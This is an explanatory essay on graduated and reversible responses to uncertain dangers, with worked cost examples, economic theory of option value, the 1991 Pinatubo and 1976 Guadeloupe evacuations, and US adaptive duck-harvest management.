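# Graduated and reversible interventions as hedges between acting too early and acting too late

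## Waiting, acting and the partial step between them

A graduated intervention is a response to a possible danger that a decision-maker takes in steps of increasing strength, without committing at any step to the next. A reversible intervention is a step that they can undo for much less than the full measure would cost. The full measure is the strongest response available, such as total evacuation, grounding a fleet of aircraft or shutting down a system. People use graduated and reversible steps when a warning is ambiguous and the full measure is expensive. Volcanologists, wildlife agencies, water managers and aviation regulators have all used them, and in 2026 AI companies and governments applied them to AI models.

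When nobody knows whether a danger is real, a decision-maker can make two mistakes. They can act on a false alarm and impose the burdens of a full response for no benefit, or they can act too late to prevent harm. A hedge is a step that limits the loss whether or not the danger is real.

Weather forecasters compare the two errors with a calculation that Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 worth of work, whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $600 in total. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs $600p on average, so running is cheaper once p passes 60/600, or 10%. This rule is correct even though as many as nine in ten alarms may be false. But people who have run up the hill for nothing stop running. When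 Roulston and Smith assumed that the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it, the best threshold for a cheap precaution rose from near zero to about 58%. They concede that the true relation between false alarms and obedience is poorly understood, but a false alarm can do much more harm than the lost hour of work if it leads people to ignore later warnings.

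The villagers can only run or stay, but most decision-makers also have options in between. These are of several kinds, which are easy to confuse. For example, an inspector might find a possibly serious crack in a road bridge. A weaker step would be to set a weight limit, which lowers the chance of collapse and keeps most of the traffic moving. A temporary step would be to close the bridge completely for a weekend of tests. A preparatory step would be to mark out a diversion and book a ferry. This doesn't reduce the strain on the bridge, but it lets the authority close the road within an hour instead of a week.

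A measure may fit only one of these descriptions. A weight limit is a weak step, but it may not be reversible, since it can stay in place for thirty years and put a haulage firm out of business for good. A diversion plan protects nobody who is on the bridge today. Clearing the bridge's blocked drains, which was due anyway, is a no-regret measure, meaning that it is worth its cost whether or not the danger proves real.

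Four methods help people choose and order such steps. Staged escalation is a planned sequence of increasingly strong steps, each tied to a stated sign of danger. No-regret measures are steps worth taking even if the alarm is false, so they are taken first. Adaptive management means running a policy as a repeated experiment, in which managers predict, act, measure and revise the next decision. Robust decision-making means testing plans against many possible futures to find plans that do acceptably in most of them.

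### A worked example

Suppose a danger is real with probability p. A full stop removes it and costs 20 (in millions of dollars, for example), whether made now or later. Waiting one period reveals whether the danger is real, but a real danger has a 30% chance of causing a loss of 500 first. Taking a partial step while waiting costs 3 and cuts that chance to 10%.

Waiting leads to no loss if the danger is not real. If the danger is real, there is a 30% chance of losing 500, which adds 150 to the expected loss. In the other 70% of cases, the decision-maker learns the truth in time and loses 20 by stopping, which adds 14. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 164 if the danger is real, and 164p overall, where p is the probability that it is real.

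The partial step always costs 3. If the danger is real, a 10% chance of losing 500 adds 50 to the expected cost, and a 90% chance of stopping later, at a cost of 20, adds 18. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the total expected cost is therefore 3 + 68p. Stopping at once costs 20 whatever p is.

| Probability that the danger is real | Wait | Partial step | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
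| 1% | 1.6 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 12% | 19.7 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 20% | 32.8 | 16.6 | 20 |
| 25% | 41.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 40% | 65.6 | 30.2 | 20 |

If the only options are waiting and stopping, the better choice changes from waiting to stopping where 164p equals 20, at a p of about 12%. Adding the partial step makes waiting best only below about 3% and stopping best only above 25%, with the partial step best in between.

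That range is wide enough that people who disagree about the danger can sometimes still agree on what to do. An official who puts the danger at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 20% will disagree about whether to wait or stop, and they may not be able to resolve this in time, but both should take the partial step if it is available.

Doctors have long had a similar rule. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease from the risks of a test and the risks and benefits of a treatment. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them. The test produces information, whereas in the example above information arrives with time anyway, and the partial step protects until it does.

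A partial step can also be useless at every probability. Suppose it still costs 3 but cuts the chance of loss only from 30% to 28%. Its expected cost is then 3 + 154.4p, which beats waiting only when p is above 31% and beats stopping only when p is below 11%, so it is never the best of the three options. A cautious official might still choose it because it looks like a compromise, and would do worse on average than by picking the better of waiting and stopping.

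A quick check for this fault is to compare the options at the probability where waiting and stopping have the same expected loss, here about 12%, since a middle option has the most to offer there. The strong step's expected loss at that point is about 11, compared with 20 for waiting or stopping and nearly 22 for the feeble step. A step that itself adds a loss of 3 has to remove at least 5 of the 30 percentage points to be the best choice at even one probability. If the feeble step added 1 instead of 3, it would be the best choice only between about 10% and 12%.

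By the same arithmetic, making the full stop easy to undo can be worth more than finding a milder measure. Suppose the stop is temporary, and the decision-maker gets back 18 of the 20 if the alarm proves false. A decision-maker who stops at once then loses 20 if the danger is real and 2 if it is not, an average loss of 2 + 18p. That is below the partial step's 3 + 68p at every probability, so the partial step is never the best choice, and stopping at once is better than waiting when the probability of danger is above about 1.4%.

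Preparation is a poor choice if it only lowers the cost of a later stop. Even if spending 3 now made the later stop free, the saving would be 14p, which exceeds 3 only when p is above 21%, and in that range stopping at once costs less. Preparation is valuable mainly when the full measure has a long lead time (the time between the decision and its effect), which the example leaves out by assuming that a stop works instantly.

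If the partial step also brought a side benefit worth 3, it would be a no-regret measure, because its net cost would be 68p, which is less than the cost of waiting at any probability above zero.

### What keeping a choice open is worth

All these figures assume that the decision-maker learns the truth at the end of the period. If p is 10% and the decision-maker has learned nothing by then but stops anyway, the average loss, including the risk run in the meantime, is 34.4 after waiting and 27.8 after the partial step. Stopping on the first day would have meant a loss of 20.

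The theory behind this usually starts from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in some important cases, lower the net benefits of the activity that causes them. An efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would run through public forests. He showed that a planner who compares options by replacing each uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

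*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), illustrates the reasoning with a forest. A government can clear the forest for farming now, or keep it for one period and find out what it is worth (it might hold valuable genetic information). If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it late yields 140. If not, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it late still yields 140. A government that commits today to keeping the forest forever gets only 60 if it turns out not to be valuable, while one that waits can clear it in that case and get 140. Economists call the gain from being able to choose later option value, or quasi-option value when they want to distinguish it from a related idea about risk aversion. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and a prospect of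 learning. The chapter notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will not be reduced.

The size of the gain in practice is less clear. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It also reports a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued a further year of learning at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and the questions were hypothetical.

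"Irreversible" has several meanings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, separates two narrower meanings, one about keeping flexibility for an uncertain future and the other about losses that are unique in kind. The example uses the first meaning, which Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The partial step's cost of 3 is such a premium. But the status quo seldom freezes completely. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it if they tried. The post adds that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and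 sometimes means missing the chance to act at all.

### Two irreversibilities

In the forest case, the irreversible act is the harmful one, so waiting also protects the forest. But a pollutant keeps accumulating while a government waits, so the argument for keeping options open seems to support both waiting and acting quickly.

In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) analyses this tension for harms that build up over time. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control, in case the equipment proves a waste. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, treats these two irreversibilities as central to the timing problem. Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner and more forcefully than a standard cost-benefit analysis would justify,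 while unrecoverable spending is a reason to act later and less forcefully. Both matter only under uncertainty, because a government that knew all the future costs and benefits would never want to reverse its decision. According to Pindyck's summary of Kolstad's result, which irreversibility matters more depends on the expected benefit of cutting emissions and on how quickly the gases leave the atmosphere compared with how quickly the equipment wears out.

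*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) has a numerical model in which small changes in the numbers can determine whether it is better to act now or wait. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy today has a net benefit of $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours it, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm rises to $30 is worth $87 million more.

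If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting at once becomes the better choice, by $162 million. If the decay rate stays at 2% but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing course after ten years, acting at once is better by $98 million. Under the model's formula, acting at once becomes the better choice when about three quarters of the cost is recoverable.

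In another version of the model, Pindyck lets the government choose how far to cut emissions, but each further ton costs more to cut than the last, and every cut is permanent. The best immediate cut is about 108,000 tons, a little over a third of the total. Waiting is worth $68 million more, because a government that waits can limit its cut to about 4,000 tons if the harm turns out low and raise it to 212,500 if it turns out high. If the first tons are much cheaper to remove, acting immediately is again the better choice. A moderate but irreversible measure may therefore be a worse hedge than a drastic one whose cost is mostly recoverable, like the one in the simpler example above.

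Kolstad's other paper of that year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, has a similar result. In its model of climate and the economy, a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility.

For climate change, most of the models that Pindyck reviewed in 2006 found that unrecoverable spending mattered more than irreversible environmental damage, which favours going slowly. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, also describes the economic effect as often the larger, and re-examines that finding for a case with an avoidable tipping point. The degree of uncertainty also matters, but its effect differs between models. In Pindyck's ten-year example, widening the possible harm from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40 raised the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million, because a government that waits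 avoids spending $2 billion on a pollutant that proves harmless. By contrast, Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, studied uncertainty about the pollution itself and advised curbing emissions at once when that uncertainty is large.

The risk of a catastrophe can justify early, strict action instead of going slowly, but only if that risk rises steeply enough as the pollutant builds up. Pindyck draws this condition from a model by Clarke and Reed. If a catastrophe is equally likely however much people pollute, the threat gives them no reason to pollute less, and even a slight reason to pollute more while they can. Pindyck also reviews work by Tsur and Zemel, who found that strongly cautious policies are best when disaster strikes at an unknown critical level of pollution. But these studies largely assumed the catastrophes they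 modeled, and in 2006 Pindyck knew of very little work on how likely one was.

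## Mount Pinatubo, 1991: evacuation in widening circles

On 2 April 1991, small steam explosions broke out high on the north side of Mount Pinatubo, a Philippine volcano that had been quiet for about 500 years. Ten weeks later it produced the world's largest eruption in more than half a century. About a million people lived in the region, including some 20,000 Aetas, who are indigenous to the mountain's slopes, and about 20,000 Americans at two military bases. More than 60,000 people left before the worst of the eruption because officials first cleared a small circle around the summit and then widened it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) sent a team to help the Philippine scientists, and USGS's *FIRE and MUD* collects their accounts.

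### From 10 kilometres to 40

A group of Aetas and a missionary nun reported the explosions to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS), which had no instruments on the mountain. Its scientists set up a seismograph and soon recorded hundreds of small earthquakes, but could not tell whether rising magma or heated groundwater was causing them. They advised everyone within 10 km of the summit to leave, and about 5,000 people did. Clearing a much larger area would have meant moving far more people on very weak evidence. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, count about 41,100 residents within 20 km of the summit and more than 331,000 between 20 and 40 km.

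During May the joint team learned more about the possible size of an eruption than about its timing. Old deposits showed that pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot ash and gas, had repeatedly covered land up to about 20 km away. The output of sulphur dioxide, a gas that magma releases, rose tenfold in two weeks. But nobody had monitored the build-up to an eruption as large as Pinatubo's earlier ones, so the team could not promise a prediction. Instead, it introduced a five-level scale of unrest on 13 May, as Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues explain in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*. Civil defence officials and military commanders could then plan a response for each level, much as in staged plans for AI emergencies.

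| Level | Signs required | Stated meaning | Declared in 1991 | Radius to evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent | – | – |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May | 10 km |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest, with faster swelling of the ground and stronger steam vents | Eruption possible within 2 weeks | 5 June | 10 km |
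| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | 20 km, at first on the west side |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June | 20 km, later 30 and 40 km |

The scientists started at Level 2 because of persistent earthquakes and rumbling. On 3 June they discussed going to Level 3, but waited to see whether new bursts of ash would continue. They raised the level on 5 June, after earthquakes and ash had increased and sulphur dioxide emissions had suddenly dropped, which suggested that something had blocked the gas's escape and pressure was building. About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps, including some who had left in April and since gone home. The scientists went to Level 4 on 7 June, when the pattern of earthquakes suggested that magma was close to the surface. The next morning, observers saw a small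 dome of lava.

On 9 June observers west of the volcano reported a pyroclastic flow, and PHIVOLCS declared Level 5. More villages emptied, bringing the number of evacuees to about 25,000. The observers had actually seen a weaker current of ash. A false sighting of a lava spine had also contributed to the earlier decision on Level 3. Newhall (2021) recalls in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* that some of the scientists in the field thought Level 5 was premature, though it gave people several extra days to leave. If the volcano had gone quiet, the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could have lost his job.

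Commanders also evacuated Clark Air Base, at the edge of the area that pyroclastic flows might reach, in stages. They sent hospital patients away early. On 10 June about 14,500 Americans drove to Subic Bay Naval Station, farther from the volcano, while about 1,500 stayed to guard and maintain the base. The mayor of the neighbouring city accused the Americans of overreacting. On 12 June the first large explosion sent ash at least 19 km into the air. Of those who had stayed, 600 then left, and the rest followed on 15 June, according to Wolfe and Hoblitt's *Overview of the Eruptions*.

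Wolfe and Hoblitt date the 30 km circle to 12 June and report at least 58,000 evacuees, while Punongbayan and colleagues date it to 14 June. PHIVOLCS extended the circle to 40 km on the evening of 15 June, hours after the climactic eruption began. That order lasted three days, and the ring had too many people for official warnings to reach them all in that time.

The scientists had a map of the valleys and plains most at risk, but they recommended circular evacuation zones because a civil defence director had told them that a zone drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest to understand. A circle is also easy to enlarge. But the method was crude, and some people fled who would have done better to stay and clear ash from their roofs. They took up transport that people in greater danger needed.

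### Why the alert came down more slowly than it went up

PHIVOLCS could raise the alert as soon as the signs worsened, but had to wait before lowering it. The wait was a week after activity fell from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours after it fell from Level 3 to Level 2.

This stand-down rule was based partly on how magma behaves. Rising magma causes earthquakes by breaking rock. Near the surface there may be no more rock to break, or the magma may lose gas, stiffen and pause. The earthquakes then subside, although the danger is as great as before or greater. An unnecessary wait is also the less serious error, since it prolongs an evacuation by a few days, while sending people home during a lull could kill them.

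The rule was not tested before the climax, because the unrest kept growing. PHIVOLCS first lowered the alert on 4 September, from Level 5 to Level 3, and reduced the circle to 10 km. The scale was harder to use in 1992. A new lava dome began to grow in the crater that July. The dome was not dangerous by itself, but it counted as an eruption, so PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5 and kept it there for months while residents could see nothing happening. Some local officials took Level 5 to mean what it had meant in 1991 and ordered people out of villages beyond the 10 km circle.

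Punongbayan and colleagues think the long alert probably lost them some of the trust they had earned. In December 1992 they reserved Level 5 for large explosions, but they lengthened to two weeks the wait before the alert could drop from Level 4 or Level 3. They also made the time windows vaguer. They had used "possible within 24 hours" to mean only that they could no longer rule out an eruption in that time, but the public took it as a prediction, and journalists complained when a day passed without an explosion.

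### Lives saved and lost

USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* credits the forecasts with saving between 5,000 and 20,000 lives. This estimate is based mostly on the Aetas living on the slopes, all but about 20 of whom got out before the eruption devastated their villages. The fact sheet assumes that most would have stayed without a warning, though some might have left anyway, frightened by the earthquakes and steam. The estimate depends on that assumption, and it comes from an agency assessing its own work, but even the lower figure is many times the number of people who died.

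The property estimate is easier to check. The American forces flew out or covered aircraft and equipment, which avoided losses of $200 million to $275 million, and airlines avoided another $50 million to $100 million with similar precautions. USGS puts the total saving at $250 million or more and the cost at about $56 million. Of that cost, $40 million went on moving, housing and feeding people, and most of the rest on earlier research and equipment. The USGS fact sheet calls the saving at least five times the cost, though $250 million is about 4.5 times. The cost figure excludes the evacuees' lost harvests and wages.

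The eruption killed 200 to 300 people by early counts, and about 400 by Newhall's later count. A typhoon arrived the same day, and its rain soaked the falling ash. Punongbayan and colleagues attribute about 180 deaths to roofs that collapsed under the wet ash. They had treated ash as a nuisance and given too little warning about roof collapse. Most of the evacuation circles did not protect people from this hazard, although the 40 km order saved some by getting them out of their houses.

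Later deaths, including some from mudflows of rain and loose ash, brought the toll above 700, according to Live Science's *Pinatubo*. Evacuation camps lacked clean water, sanitation and shelter, and CDC's *Surveillance in Evacuation Camps After the Eruption of Mt. Pinatubo, Philippines* found that diarrhoea, measles and respiratory infections were the main causes of death there. Early evacuation did not cause all of these deaths, since the eruption destroyed the Aetas' villages and would have left any survivors homeless anyway. But although moving people cost relatively little, it was not a harmless precaution.

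### Why steps suited Pinatubo

The deadliest hazard, pyroclastic flows, weakened with distance and reached 12 to 16 km from the vent on 15 June, so officials could protect the people in most danger by moving a small part of the population. The warning signs also grew stronger in the days before the eruption, which gave officials a reason to widen the circle and residents a reason to obey. Clark needed only a day to move 14,500 people by road, because commanders had begun planning in May and sped up the planning as the alert rose. The early levels would have been much less useful if the danger had struck everywhere at once or if the population had needed a month to move.

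Even so, the margin was small, with only a week between Level 3 and the first large explosion. On 2 June Richard Hoblitt, one of the scientists, had objected that the scale made no allowance for a sudden eruption with little further warning. He later credited much of the evacuation's success to the volcano's timing, Live Science reports.

For many residents, an official warning was not enough to make them leave. Tayag and colleagues interviewed 234 residents after the eruption and found that 58% had left when and as officials advised. Another 23% delayed, and 6% sent away only part of the household or let someone go back. Some had crops to harvest or animals to look after, and others did not expect the eruption to reach them. In one settlement, a pastor persuaded reluctant residents to go, but they put off leaving until morning and spent the night in caves, where pyroclastic flows killed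 them.

The explosions of 12 June happened in clear weather, killed few people and convinced most of the remaining sceptics. Newhall believes more Aetas would have died if the volcano had gone straight to its largest eruption, because people were still leaving on the morning of 15 June. Newhall also thinks the magma could have stalled underground at any time up to the end of May, in which case the evacuation would have looked like a false alarm.

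### Guadeloupe, 1976

Something similar had happened 15 years earlier at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a dated record of the crisis. After a year of increasing earthquakes, a steam explosion on 8 July 1976 caused about 25,000 people to flee without an evacuation order. Officials had a contingency plan with alert levels but did not activate the first level. The prefect, who represented the French government, asked people to return to normal life, and nearly all were home by 22 July.

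In August the volcano's ash appeared to contain fresh glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 10 August a visiting expert, John Tomblin, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was, or one in eight overall. Officials evacuated the nearest villages on 12 August and a wider area on the 13th. On the 15th the prefect extended the evacuation order to the whole danger zone of 73,600 people. A day later the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

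No major eruption followed. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions over nine months and killed nobody. The glass came from an eruption in about 1530. In *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983) interpret the episode as a "still-born" eruption, in which magma rose but did not reach the surface. People stayed away for four to six months, at an estimated cost of $342 million. That is about six times the USGS total for Pinatubo, although the two estimates may not cover the same costs. USGS counts a similar number of evacuees at Pinatubo. In *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) describe lasting damage to the economy of the capital, Basse-Terre, and a distrust of scientists that continued after the crisis.

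The decision to evacuate was probably still reasonable. In 2007, Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists to judge how strongly each kind of evidence available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. Their combined answers gave a probability of about 40% for a magmatic eruption as of 31 August, and 50% for no eruption. The figures are rough because the experts knew how the crisis had ended and could not entirely set aside what volcanologists had learned since. But with tens of thousands of people nearby, even Tomblin's figure of one in eight would have been a serious risk.

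Guadeloupe's evacuation had steps, but officials took the main ones within four days. More careful steps could have made it less disruptive. From 6 September, officials let people back into most of the zone to work during the day, and from the 15th they let residents of two outlying areas stay overnight, because a new map showed much less danger there. If that map had been ready in mid-August, some of these residents might never have had to leave. Daytime access in August would have been riskier. Many scientists feared that the worst explosion would come at the start of an eruption, as at Mont Pelée on nearby Martinique in 1902, and workers inside the zone might then have had no time to get out.

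Acting in steps could not have settled whether magma would reach the surface, and several weeks of waiting didn't settle it either. Recorded earthquakes fell from 5,989 in August to 1,716 in September, still 114 times the normal rate, then rose to 2,315 in October. Under a stand-down rule like Pinatubo's, the waiting period begins only when activity drops to a lower level, so such a rule might well have kept people away just as long. In November an international committee judged the direct risk to be low and recommended that people return. Officials ended the evacuation on 15 December, and explosions continued until 1 March.

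## Duck hunting in North America: learning from each year's rules

Every year, the US Fish and Wildlife Service decides how long the duck season should be and how many ducks each hunter may shoot in a day. If it allows too much hunting, it can see the effect in later duck counts and tighten the rules. Officials at Pinatubo and La Soufrière each had only one crisis to manage, so they could not try a different response at the next eruption. Repeated decisions like the Service's are well suited to adaptive management, which means treating a policy as a repeated experiment.

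The ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed the method in the 1970s. Rist and colleagues write in *Adaptive management* that the two were reacting to how little managers knew about the systems they oversaw, and to frustrating attempts to predict those systems with models. Holling and his co-authors set out the approach in a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Ruhl and Fischman (2010) explain in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* that Holling's group objected to environmental reviews in which an agency predicts all of a project's effects and then decides once. The group thought ecosystems were too changeable for that, and wanted managers to define success beforehand, monitor the results and be willing to change course.

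Walters (1986), in *Adaptive management of renewable resources*, went further and called for "actively adaptive, probing, deliberately experimental policies". In passive learning, managers act on the best current model, watch what happens and update the model. Active learning adds steps chosen partly so that managers can learn from the results.

Suppose a manager estimates that each of two similar bays can supply 100 tons of fish a year, but suspects that the true figure is 200. A passive learner sets both quotas at 100 and may never find out, because the fish can sustain that catch either way. An active learner raises the quota to 200 in one bay and compares the two stocks. The higher quota may damage the stock in that bay, so the experiment is worth doing only if the result will change the quotas for years afterwards.

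### The mallard programme

The Service adopted adaptive management for duck hunting in 1995. It concentrates on mallards, which make up a large part of the ducks that American hunters shoot and have usually been a good guide to the state of other species. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the programme's report for the 2025 season, describes a small set of season packages for each of four flyways, or migration routes. These are the packages for the Mississippi Flyway:

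| Package | Season | Daily limit, all ducks | Daily limit, mallards | Expected share of adult male mallards shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | – | – | 0.9% (mostly in Canada) |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 2 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 4 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 4 | 11.1% |

Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting deaths are additive, coming on top of deaths from other causes, or compensatory, partly offset because fewer ducks die of other causes after a heavy hunting season. They were also unsure how strongly crowding reduces breeding. The Service combined the two possible answers to each question into four rival models and gave each a weight, the probability that it was the best of the four.

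Every spring, crews in aircraft count ducks and ponds over about 1.3 million square miles of Alaska, Canada and the north-central United States. Ground crews recount part of the prairie routes because observers in the air miss birds. *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) gives duck estimates for this area going back to 1955. The Service compared each model's prediction with the new count, raised the weights of the models that had come closest, and used the new weights to choose the next season's rules.

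The Service chooses the package from a table. For every combination of mallard and pond numbers, a computer works out which package would give hunters the most ducks over the long run, which requires keeping the population healthy. In the 2025 table, if there are 5 million ponds and the previous season was liberal, the season is closed at 4 million mallards or fewer, restrictive from 4.25 to 4.75 million, moderate at 5 million and liberal from 5.25 million. With 3 million ponds, a liberal season requires 6 million mallards. The Service had counted 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds in 2024, so the table gave a liberal season.

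At 5 million ponds, the moderate season occupies only one row of the table. The rows are 0.25 million ducks apart, which is also the standard error of the 2024 count. An ordinary counting error could therefore lead the Service to choose a package one step too liberal or too restrictive, but neighbouring packages differ by only a few ducks shot in every hundred.

### One year's update

Suppose there are just two models, each with a weight of 50%. The compensatory model predicts 8.0 million mallards next spring and the additive model predicts 7.0 million. Each prediction has a standard error of 0.5 million, which measures how far the count is likely to be from the prediction even if the model is right. The survey then finds 7.2 million.

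The compensatory model has missed by 0.8 million, or 1.6 standard errors, and the additive model by 0.2 million, or 0.4 standard errors. If errors follow a bell curve, the relative likelihood of a miss of z standard errors is exp(−z²/2). That gives 0.278 for the compensatory model and 0.923 for the additive one. Bayes' rule multiplies each old weight by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

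new weight of the additive model = (0.5 × 0.923) / (0.5 × 0.923 + 0.5 × 0.278) ≈ 0.77

The additive model's weight rises to about 77%, and the compensatory model's falls to 23%. If the standard error had been 1 million instead of 0.5 million, the additive model's weight would have reached only 57%.

Managers also learn less from a year when the models make similar predictions. If the predictions had differed by 0.2 million instead of 1 million, a count exactly equal to the additive prediction would have raised that model's weight to just 52%. On average, 25 such years would supply as much evidence as one year with a gap of 1 million. This is the main argument for active learning, since managers can sometimes widen the gap by choosing an unusually strict or generous season.

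The weights measure only how well each model predicts relative to the other. If the survey had found 9.5 million ducks, both models' predictions would have been far off, by three and five standard errors, yet the compensatory model's weight would have risen above 99.9%.

### What changed after 1995

The weights on the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's four models had hardly changed by 1999. That year, all four models underestimated the change in the population. The Service's report for the 2022 season suggests that the models may have lacked some important factor. In 2002 the Service corrected them for an 11% upward bias in the growth rate of mid-continent mallards. It also began to include every source of prediction error when it updated the weights, which tends to make the weights change more slowly.

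The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2006) gives weights from partway through the programme. The last published update used the 2019 survey.

| Hypothesis | 1995 | 2006 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting deaths are additive | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| Crowding reduces breeding only weakly | 50% | 91% | Over 99% |

So the programme came close to settling the question about crowding, at least among these models, but not the one about hunting. After 24 years, the additive hypothesis had gained less weight than it gains from one count in the example above. The Service also warns that a model can predict well for reasons largely unrelated to the biology it assumes.

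Both of the favoured hypotheses are reasons for caution, because if hunting deaths are additive and a thinned-out population breeds only slightly better, ducks recover slowly from overhunting. But the mallard season stayed liberal every year from 1998 through 2024, and the Service's calculation for 2025 gave the same result, because there were enough ducks. Estimates of the mid-continent population between 1992 and 2024 ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million, and the 2025 table prescribes a liberal season everywhere in that range.

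In practice, the Service learned passively. It says it has no experience "so far" with the moderate and restrictive packages, and it estimates their effects by adjusting older predictions. A moderate season in a year when ducks were plentiful would have supplied some direct evidence, but hunters in the Mississippi Flyway would have lost 15 days of hunting. The decision not to try one is hard to fault, since a better estimate would probably not have changed the Service's choice while mallards were so numerous.

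The Service did learn something from a smaller change in 2002, when it let moderate and liberal seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had expected this to raise the share of mid-continent mallards shot by about 2 percentage points, but the latest estimate of the increase is 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The Service points out that this is weak evidence, because it had no control group and did not assign the new dates at random.

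Some changes to the rules came from negotiation. In 2003 the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 the Service removed Alaska's ducks from that population, and subtracting them from the threshold gave 5.25 million. Simulations showed that this threshold would make closures 70% more frequent in the two central flyways, so the Service settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same.

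The pandemic stopped the main surveys in 2020 and 2021, and by the 2024 season the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four weighted models with a single integrated one. The new model combines several kinds of data and estimates the size of the effects of hunting and crowding, instead of weighing fixed assumptions about them against each other. Its estimates begin in 1974, so they include the stricter seasons of 1985 to 1993.

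That older evidence may soon matter more. Dooley and colleagues put the 2026 count in the main survey area at 5.9 million mallards, 11% below 2025 and 26% below the long-term average. Murphey (2026), in *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, reports that this is the lowest figure since 1993, but that the Service will probably recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. Murphey writes for Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with close ties to hunters. Its scientists mostly blame drought for the decline. They may well be right, but decades of liberal seasons are a poor test of what stricter ones would do. With about as many ponds as there were in 2026 (4.8 million), the 2025 table sets the minimum for a liberal season at 5.5 million mallards. Another 11% fall would bring the count to about 5.25 million, where the season would be moderate. This comparison is rough because the survey area and the table's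 population differ slightly and the Service recalculates the table every year.

Rules for other ducks have changed more. The Service raised the daily limit for pintails from one bird to three for the 2025 season because a new model of the species had replaced the old one, even though the count had fallen from 2.22 million to 1.97 million. It kept the restrictive package for scaup. Outdoor Life's *Good News for Duck Hunters* describes the return of a four-mallard limit in the Atlantic Flyway under another new model, and HuntingLife reports that this limit will now drop to three. Limits can be raised or lowered, but a change of model can affect them as much as a change in the number of ducks.

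### Plans without experiments

Most attempts to use the method elsewhere failed in the sense that nobody ever ran the experimental programme. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, found this after reviewing more than 100 cases, ranging from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. He blames three institutional problems: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments need, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and too few people would do the hard work of planning and leading a new kind of programme.

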